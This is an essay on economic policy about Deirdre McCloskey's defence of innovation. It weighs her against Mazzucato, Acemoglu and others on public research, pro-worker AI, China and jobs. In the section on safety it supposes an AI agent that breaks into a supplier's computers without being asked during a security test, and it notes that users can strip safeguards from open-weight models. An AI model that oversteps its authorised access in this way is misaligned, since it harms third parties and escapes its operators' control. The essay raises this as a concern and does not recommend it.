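McCloskey said she has slowly changed her mind and become convinced that the safety net has "grave dangers". She said lobbyists capture it easily, and counts 1,500 of them in Washington for the pharmaceutical industry alone. She also says that farm subsidies go to rich farmers and that public schools are run largely for the benefit of teachers. In *Equality of Permission* (McCloskey 2024), she blames the drug lobby for the law that stops Americans buying medicines abroad, where they can cost a tenth as much. She would be "perfectly happy with a ten percent government", as a share of national income, if it really helped the poor and defended the country.

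She has a point about capture, since the innovator in the second act of the Bourgeois Deal is tempted to do this. But lobbyists can also pay for inaction, such as a regulator's failure to challenge a merger, and a smaller government would offer more inaction of this kind.

McCloskey's 10 percent budget is also very tight. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, report that Americans spend about 18 percent of GDP on health care and that public insurance pays 43 percent of the bill. That public share is nearly 8 percent of GDP, before any spending on schools, pensions or defense. The budget could cover help for the poor alone, because much of that health spending goes to retired people who are not poor, but it could not cover social insurance for everybody, which is what Mounk was defending.

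McCloskey's cautionary example is Sweden, where she says 78 percent of production went through the state before a crisis in the 1990s forced reforms. The usual estimate puts peak public spending nearer 70 percent of GDP, during a banking collapse. Sweden then introduced school vouchers and cut back, but its public spending is still about half of GDP, and it came second in the 2025 Global Innovation Index. Sweden's record supports her case for reforming a welfare state but not for shrinking one to a tenth of the economy.

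In *Equality of Permission*, McCloskey accepts that Mill had an argument for taxing people to educate the poor, since an illiterate public endangers everyone. She objects that the same argument would justify state action on anything that affects other people. Other people's failure to use deodorant also affects us, and we don't want the state to make them use it. But a voter can easily distinguish illiteracy from body odor by asking how much harm each does and what it costs to prevent.

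### Who took the risks behind the internet?

A government of 10 percent would have little left for research, which the economist Mariana Mazzucato thinks would be a disaster. In *The Entrepreneurial State*, a 2011 pamphlet that became a book, she argues that private investors avoid technologies whose payoff is distant and impossible to estimate, so public agencies take the early risks and companies arrive later and keep the profits. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which depends on the internet, GPS and touch screens. Nintil's *Thoughts on Mariana Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* makes clear that she doesn't claim the state invented the phone, but she thinks the state played a crucial part.

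McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi, an Italian historian of political thought, replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that officials cannot know which ideas will be profitable. McCloskey likes to quote Adam Smith's view that no human wisdom or knowledge could be sufficient for directing private industry. The economist Arthur Diamond gives a more practical version of the argument in the IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020). He says officials are less immersed in a problem than entrepreneurs and are not free to follow hunches.

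McCloskey and Mingardi also say that funding one input is not the same as making the product. In an article for AIER, they point out that the city built the road outside Google's office, but nobody credits the city with the search engine. They think Mazzucato forgets that people find alternatives, so an input the state paid for might have come from somewhere else. In a passage that an AIER reviewer quotes, they write that if the state spends a third to a half of national income, there will be plenty of good examples to cherry-pick.

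The road is a poor comparison because it serves Google and the bakery next door alike, whereas the money for computer networks went to the people inventing them. The point about alternatives is much better, and it can be partly checked against the history of the internet.

Greenstein (2011), in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*, describes how the internet began. From the late 1960s DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for work on packet switching, which cuts a message into pieces that can travel by different routes, so the network keeps working if a line breaks. The agency's officers picked outstanding researchers, gave them a lot of money and freedom, and set no deadlines for particular inventions. In 1985 DARPA handed part of the network to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which spent about $200 million on it over ten years and then opened it to business.

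Mazzucato can point out that the government paid for two decades of work on the internet before there was a market for it. AT&T declined to take over the network in the early 1970s. Private companies sold online services before the 1990s, but Greenstein puts their revenue at several hundred million dollars, compared with $39 billion for internet access alone in 2006. The open internet replaced most of these services. A company trying to keep its customers would have had little reason to publish a design that let any rival connect.

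McCloskey and Mingardi also have good evidence. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so its refusal is weak evidence of what a competitive market would have done. DARPA didn't foresee the uses that mattered. Robert Kahn, one of its managers, said the agency would never have funded a network for the sake of e-mail. DARPA also restricted who could connect, which drove frustrated researchers to start their own networks. The NSF barred ordinary commerce. Online shops, search engines and auctions came after the restrictions ended, when thousands of firms experimented and most failed.

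Each side is right about a different stage of the network's development. Public money probably produced an open network sooner than private firms would have, and private firms found out what it was good for. DARPA also succeeded by funding clever people and mostly leaving them alone, which McCloskey ought to like. Her argument from officials' ignorance is strong against those who choose products, but much weaker against those who pay for research without knowing where it will lead.

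One success can't show whether public research pays on average. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied major changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War, using only those that were largely unexpected and not responses to the state of the economy. After civilian research funding rose, business productivity began to climb, with the clearest effects 8 to 15 years later. They estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent and credit government research with a fifth of post-war productivity growth in business.

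We can roughly check that return using their other figures. They find that 1 percent more civilian research capital raises output by about 0.06 percent, and this capital averages 3.9 percent of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so an extra dollar of this capital yields about $1.50 of output a year.

The estimate relies heavily on a few big swings, such as the space race, so the exact figure is uncertain. For military research, Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign of lasting productivity gains within 15 years. This weakens the case for generalising from DARPA, although most military research money goes to weapons development and only a little to the kind of open-ended work that led to the internet. The estimate also does not justify every public investment. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Liberalism and the Great Enrichment* (2025), McCloskey has recently criticised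 Europe's trillion-dollar spending plans, which differ from grants to universities.

### Steering AI towards workers

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want the state to influence what kind of technology companies build, not only how much. In the Atlantic in 2025, Autor and James Manyika drew the basic distinction between machines that replace experts and machines that collaborate with them. In their 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

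Its main example is aircraft maintenance. One imaginary AI tool guides an untrained person through each repair, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. A second suggests tests to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and provides practice cases. Both tools get the aircraft repaired, but only the second makes a mechanic's training worth more.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too little of the second kind. If a firm's workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on what they know, its managers gain by making them replaceable, even with a slightly less productive machine, since shareholders keep the savings on wages. Developers build what managers will buy, and many are trying anyway to build machines that outperform people at everything.

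The paper makes nine proposals. McCloskey and Carden's book predates the paper, so the second column below is an inference from their reasoning.

| Proposal | What McCloskey and Carden would probably say |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and schools to encourage tools that support staff | No. Officials would be choosing the tools |
| Build up AI expertise in government | No. It gives credentialed experts more power |
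| Give research grants for human–AI collaboration | No. Inventors matter more than grants |
| Award the money through competitions and prizes | Better, but officials still set the goal |
| Tax labour and machines more equally | Yes, if it means lower taxes on labour |
| Enforce antitrust law against dominant AI firms | Yes to more competitors, but they would distrust the enforcer |
| Give workers a say in how firms use AI | No, if it becomes a veto on new methods |
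| Give people rights over the expertise that firms use to train AI | Doubtful. McCloskey accepts short patents but wants ideas to spread |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Yes, gladly |

The tax proposal shows how policy already steers technology. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $105 in software before tax, and that taxes add 25 percent to the wages and 5 percent to the software. The firm pays $125 for the worker or about $110 for the software, so it automates even though the worker was cheaper before tax. Officials can remove that bias without predicting anything, and someone who wants to be left alone should welcome its removal.

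McCloskey and Carden's strongest answer to the rest would be that nobody can tell in advance which tools are pro-worker. The economist Joshua Gans similarly complains that he doesn't know what the term means, even after reading the paper. Acemoglu and colleagues partly support this point. They only tentatively call a search tool used by American patent examiners pro-worker, because it might just let examiners do the same work faster. If three leading economists can't confidently classify a tool that is already in use, a grant officer will struggle to classify one that doesn't exist yet. The classification may also change, since a tool that needs an expert to work with it this year may not need one next year.

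But the point about ignorance doesn't answer the argument about managers, who may know which machine is more productive and still buy the other one. McCloskey would probably say, as she does about union wages, that competition passes the saving on to customers. That works if the firm has close competitors, but otherwise the saving goes to shareholders and society is left with the less productive machine.

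### China

China is the hardest case for McCloskey, because its government intervenes everywhere and its firms innovate quickly. Mounk suggested to her that China is arguably ahead of the West in electric cars and much of robotics, even though it lacks free speech and liberal institutions.

McCloskey replied that the Chinese Communist Party had adopted capitalism in all but name. After 1978 it let people open shops, start factories and move to the coast, as some 200 million did. The technologies they first used, such as electric light, came from free societies. Where Chinese researchers can discuss technical ideas freely, she expects the same results as anywhere else, even if they can't discuss politics. In some fields, such as building, she thinks China is freer than Britain or the United States. She notes that China's income per person is still only about the world average, and she expects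 Xi Jinping to hold the country back.

This argument is convincing for the first decades of China's growth. The state had owned nearly everything under Mao, and incomes rose quickly when it allowed private business. The argument fits electric cars less well, because the government chose that sector long before most foreign carmakers took it seriously. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that the government had given the industry about $231 billion in support since 2009.

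The Chinese state did not choose the winning firms, though. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how it picks an industry, subsidises many entrants and lets them compete, and most fail. Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, found that subsidies to listed Chinese companies tended to go to the less productive ones and did not make them more productive afterwards. This supports McCloskey and Mingardi's view of what officials can know about individual firms. It does not settle whether officials can sensibly pick an industry, but they seem to have done so in electric cars.

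McCloskey's explanation also risks becoming impossible to refute. If China innovates in batteries, she can say that its battery engineers must be free, and if another Chinese industry stagnates, she can say that the Party must have interfered. To test the idea, someone would have to measure how free each industry was before knowing how much it innovated. If freedom to trade and tinker is enough for growth, without free speech or a vote, then growth requires a much narrower liberalism than the one she defends.

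## What the argument implies for artificial intelligence

McCloskey and Carden's book came out two years before ChatGPT. Each of them has commented on artificial intelligence since then, separately and briefly.

McCloskey (2023) wrote *The AI Panic is Insane* in response to the hundreds of technology leaders who had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She thinks people have always made things that do some of their thinking for them. A bow takes over part of the aiming that a spear thrower does by hand, and a loom run by punched cards saves the weaver from working out which colour comes next. In 2024 she made the same case in "AI Is Nothing New", part of *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a Reason magazine collection by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others. She takes a standard definition of AI, a computer system that does tasks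 normally requiring human intelligence, and removes the word "computer". The remaining words also describe a phrase book, writing and language itself. Both pieces end with a warning against regulation.

Removing the word proves less than McCloskey thinks. A phrase book translates only after a reader has found the right page, and it can't do other work, such as her accounts. McCloskey also grants that arrows and cars, like atomic bombs, "can get out of hand, and make us go extinct". But no country lets private citizens build atomic bombs, and nothing in the column suggests she thinks any should. So one of her own examples is an invention that people aren't free to try. Whether AI should also be restricted depends on facts about AI that can't be learned from the history of the bow.

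Carden is more enthusiastic, and in an essay for AIER he calls AI "a monumental achievement of creative cooperation" that frees time for other creative work. In *AI and the Art of Judgment*, Carden (2026) discusses students who submit AI's work as their own. He says he loves generative AI and uses it constantly, and he sees cheating as an ethical problem rather than a technological one.

### What the book would recommend

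The next three points are inferences from the book's reasoning. Equality of permission would let anyone build or sell an AI system without a licence, since a licensing office is what McCloskey and Carden mean by the Bureaucratic Deal. It would also rule out laws that protect existing jobs, such as the ban on self-driving cars that Senator Josh Hawley supports. Because McCloskey and Carden distrust state direction in general, they should oppose subsidies for AI as well as restrictions on it. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, that American policy is speeding up AI, partly to beat China.

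McCloskey and Carden would also reject centrally planned retraining, and AI strengthens McCloskey's point that officials can't foresee which occupations will last. Tawil finds that serious forecasters disagree about whether AI will replace much white-collar work within a decade or over several decades. But workers can't foresee which occupations will last either. One of Tawil's suggestions, wage insurance, would top up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one, without anyone having to guess the right occupation in advance.

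Other free-market writers have drawn similar conclusions. Marinho (2025), in *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence*, uses Friedrich Hayek's ideas about spontaneous order to argue that AI is too complex for central regulation. Zach Weissmueller, in the collection that includes McCloskey's piece, compares AI to nuclear power. American companies built and began operating 48 reactors between 1967 and 1979, but the two that opened in Georgia in 2022 and 2023 took almost 17 years and cost over $28 billion. He also warns that broad rules protect big firms. A $10 million compliance bill would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but all of it at a company with $10 million in sales.

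People who share these premises can still worry about AI. The economist Daniel Sutter notes that several researchers fear AI could cause human extinction within about ten years. In *Do we need AI for growth?* (2026), he proposes more economic freedom as a safe alternative source of growth. This is consistent with McCloskey's account of the causes of the Great Enrichment.

### When a machine is better at everything

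Earlier machines left people other work to do. According to Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026), by 1900 there were too few American blacksmiths to have their own census category, but the factories that replaced them needed workers. AI may be different because it can do many kinds of work. OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the tasks take professionals seven hours on average. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time on a subset of 220 tasks.

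Economists often reply with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. An article for Econlib, an economics website, illustrates it with a master weaver who is better than an apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because doing so would take the master away from the loom.

Here is an example with numbers. Suppose an AI system and a person can each do two kinds of work.

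| Output in one hour | Contracts checked | Customer calls handled |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI could check 2 contracts in the time it takes to handle a call, while the person could check only half a contract in the time they take to handle one. If the person spends an hour on calls instead of contracts, they check 1 fewer contract and handle 2 more calls. The AI can then handle 2 fewer calls and use the fifth of an hour this frees to check 4 more contracts. The firm handles the same number of calls as before and checks 3 more contracts.

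So there is always something useful for the person to do. But this says nothing about a living wage. The firm could get those 2 calls from a fifth of an hour of AI time, so it won't pay the person more than that costs. If the AI costs $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $20. If it costs $10 an hour, the limit is $2, and at $1 it is 20 cents. In general

w ≤ c × h/a

where w is the hourly wage, c is the price of an hour of AI time, and h and a are what the person and the AI produce in an hour at the task where the person compares best. The person's comparative advantage is the same at every price. Horses could still pull things after the lorry arrived, but farmers got rid of most of them once their work no longer paid for their feed.

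Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model of automation with Acemoglu, gets a similar result for a whole economy. By Econlib's account, wages in his 2025 model converge to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls as that cost falls. Total pay could still rise. If labour's share fell from 60 to 6 percent while national income rose 20-fold, total pay would double. Cheap AI would also lower the price of many things workers buy, though it wouldn't increase the supply of land.

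The Econlib article offers some comfort by arguing that computing power may stay scarce. Its physical argument is weak. It gives the spacing of transistor gates on today's chips as 48 nanometres and the smallest possible gate as 0.34, and concludes that chips can become only about 140 times denser. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and chips are flat, so even on these figures density could rise by a factor of about 140 × 140, or nearly 20,000. The economic argument is better. If people keep finding new uses for computing as it gets cheaper, they will bid up its price, and c will stay high enough to support wages. Nobody knows whether demand will keep pace with supply.

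The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?* takes the optimistic view to its limit, arguing that if AI became better than people at literally everything, everything would be free and unemployment wouldn't matter. That is true for someone who owns the machines or has a claim on what they produce. Someone with only her labour to sell would need such a claim, most obviously through the kind of safety net that McCloskey wants to shrink.

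### Jobs so far

The best-known evidence that AI has started to eliminate jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, has fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, with no such fall among older workers.

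The 16 percent decline is relative to employment in the less exposed jobs, so if that employment had grown by 10 percent, the actual fall would be about 8 percent. The timing also makes the cause harder to identify, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors allow for shocks that hit a whole firm, and the pattern remains when they leave out technology companies. That makes AI a plausible cause, but firms may have had other reasons to stop hiring juniors in particular.

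Other researchers find very little effect on jobs or pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2 percent. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. Bertolami (2026), in *What Happened To The So-Called AI Job Apocalypse?*, reports that a more recent Stanford review also found no large-scale job destruction.

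These findings can all be true. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2 percent of the workforce and 16 percent of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by only about 0.3 percent, which is easy to miss in national figures. We also can't learn much about graduates whom nobody hired from average effects on Danish workers who already have jobs.

If the payroll result holds up, AI is hurting a different group of workers than the dial telephone did. Established operators lost most from the dial telephone, while the young women who came after them found other work. With AI, established workers are keeping their jobs and newcomers are struggling to get hired, perhaps because a senior programmer with an AI assistant no longer needs a junior one. That is also a problem for employers, who will eventually need new senior programmers.

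McCloskey would expect new kinds of jobs to appear, as they have before. Tawil notes that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Bertolami calculates that America gained 1.3 new jobs over the last two decades for every one lost in disrupted sectors, because nearly 20 million jobs disappeared and total payrolls grew by 25.7 million. He actually understates his case. Payroll growth is what remains after subtracting losses, so the rest of the economy must have added nearly 46 million jobs, or about 2.3 for each one lost. (A growing population accounts for many of them.)

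Speed matters more than this ratio for the people affected. Bertolami measures it by the "disruption half-life", the time an occupation takes to lose half its peak employment. Farming's share of American jobs took about a century to halve. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Studies so far have found no sign of displacement that fast, but they mostly measure the effects of chatbots, not of AI agents that carry out whole projects.

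### Will people still do the persuading?

In a passage from *Bourgeois Equality* (2016) quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, McCloskey predicts that work will be "more and more about decisions and persuading others to agree", with less of it done by hand. She thinks economists have feared technological unemployment because they leave out persuasion when they measure the national product.

In *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion* (1995), McCloskey and Arjo Klamer estimated how much of the work in each American occupation consists of changing people's minds. They counted all of a lawyer's work and smaller fractions of many other jobs. The total was about a quarter of national income. Gerry Antioch of the Australian Treasury repeated the exercise in 2013 and got 30 percent. The fractions are guesses, but it is hard to believe the true figure is small.

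But language models are good at persuasion. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. When the model knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a person in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders a bonus when they talked someone into a particular quiz answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still succeeded about 8 percentage points more often than they did, whether the answer was right or wrong.

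Those models are now old, and their successors are far more capable. AI can also do much of the analysis behind an argument. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, describes tools that can do much of an economist's work, including a site for economic analysis that the Harvard economist Jason Furman built with AI.

But McCloskey and Klamer counted persuasion at work, which is not quite the same as winning a short chat with a stranger. A good deal of it depends on who is doing the persuading. A buyer believes a supplier who would lose her reputation by lying, and employees listen to a manager partly because he can promote them. People may keep persuasion of this kind for a long time, since a model has no reputation or career of its own to lose. It makes up much less than a quarter of the economy, though we don't know how much less.

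### Copying the leaders

Even if wages suffer, customers could still get AI cheaply if imitators appear in the second act of the Bourgeois Deal, and so far they have appeared quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on tests of mathematics and programming. R1 is an "open-weight" model, meaning anyone can download and run it, so other firms could sell access too. Prices have fallen, as the deal predicts. Econlib reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. In July 2026 Mounk thought China was probably still somewhat behind the United States in AI, but well ahead of Western Europe.

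Copying at that speed should leave the innovators very little of the gain. If a developer's advantage halves every six months, the decay rate in the formula behind Nordhaus's estimate is about 140 percent a year, compared with the 20 percent he assumed. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a developer who at first kept 10 percent of the gain would end up with about a third of 1 percent of the total.

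This calculation covers a single model, and the leading companies keep bringing out new ones, so they can stay ahead and charge for it. Profits may also go to whoever owns the inputs that are hardest to copy, such as advanced chips. The leaders also face the temptation McCloskey and Carden describe. OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. Those are private contracts, which McCloskey and Carden would presumably tolerate, but asking the government to shut out foreign models would break the deal. McCloskey told Mounk that America and Europe should let in Chinese electric cars, and the same reasoning applies to Chinese AI.

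The open-weight models that do most to keep prices down are also the hardest to control. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, and a user with the weights can train the safeguards out of it.

### Safety is a separate question

We can't tell from an argument about who gains from an innovation whether the innovation will act against its users' wishes. An AI system could be cheap, popular and good for employment and still be dangerous. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to test the security of the company's network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers without being asked, because that is the quickest way to finish. We can't judge how likely such a break-in is from the agent's price or its effect on jobs.

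McCloskey compares AI to a bow, but a bow can only miss its target, while an AI system can pursue one its user didn't choose. The usual market remedy only partly addresses this problem. Customers will abandon an AI system that wrecks their own files, but they have less reason to abandon one that does their work well and harms somebody else.

Weissmueller suggests light regulation combined with strict liability, under which those responsible pay for damage even if they weren't careless. This suits innovism because nobody needs permission to start and the innovator bears more of the cost of failure. It should work for ordinary accidents. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that costs a hundred times what the company is worth. Liability also can't work after human extinction, because nobody would be left to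 sue. For risks of that size, the book's reasoning offers no substitute for stopping some things before they happen.

Economists who argue about jobs also argue about whether AI acts against human objectives, and they sometimes conflate the two subjects. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu says that today's models are obviously doing things that conflict with human objectives, but asks whose objectives we mean, since AI leaders' interests may differ from everyone else's. That is a fair question about power, but an agent that breaks into a supplier's computers may not be serving anyone's objectives, even those of the people who run the AI company.

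### Mokyr's worry

Joel Mokyr is as calm about jobs as McCloskey. The Daily Economy reports that on the day he won the Nobel Prize in 2025, he said the main concern was labour scarcity, not technological unemployment. He thinks investment in AI looks like a speculative bubble, but he still wants faster innovation because ageing populations and climate change are urgent problems.

According to Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI* (2026), the laureate is worried about institutions: the tolerance of heretical ideas, the competition that restrains dominant firms, and the public bodies that decide which claims about the world count as established. McCloskey would agree about heresy and competition but would probably be warier of the public bodies, since lobbyists can capture them. But someone has to find out whether an AI model is dangerous, and its developer has a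 conflict of interest. A public laboratory with no power to license models could test them and publish the results. This would give customers and courts better information and leave equality of permission largely intact.

The speed of change could strain institutions more than McCloskey or Mokyr allows. AEI's *The End of Work* quotes the growth economist Ben Jones, who has considered forecasts that AI will make the economy grow by 30 percent a year. At that rate, the 14-fold rise in world income since 1820 would happen again in about ten years. Jones argues that this would require creative destruction on an unprecedented scale, and that people who saw their skills and property becoming worthless would try to stop it. The Bourgeois Deal gives them no right to stop it, but in a democracy they can vote to give themselves that right.
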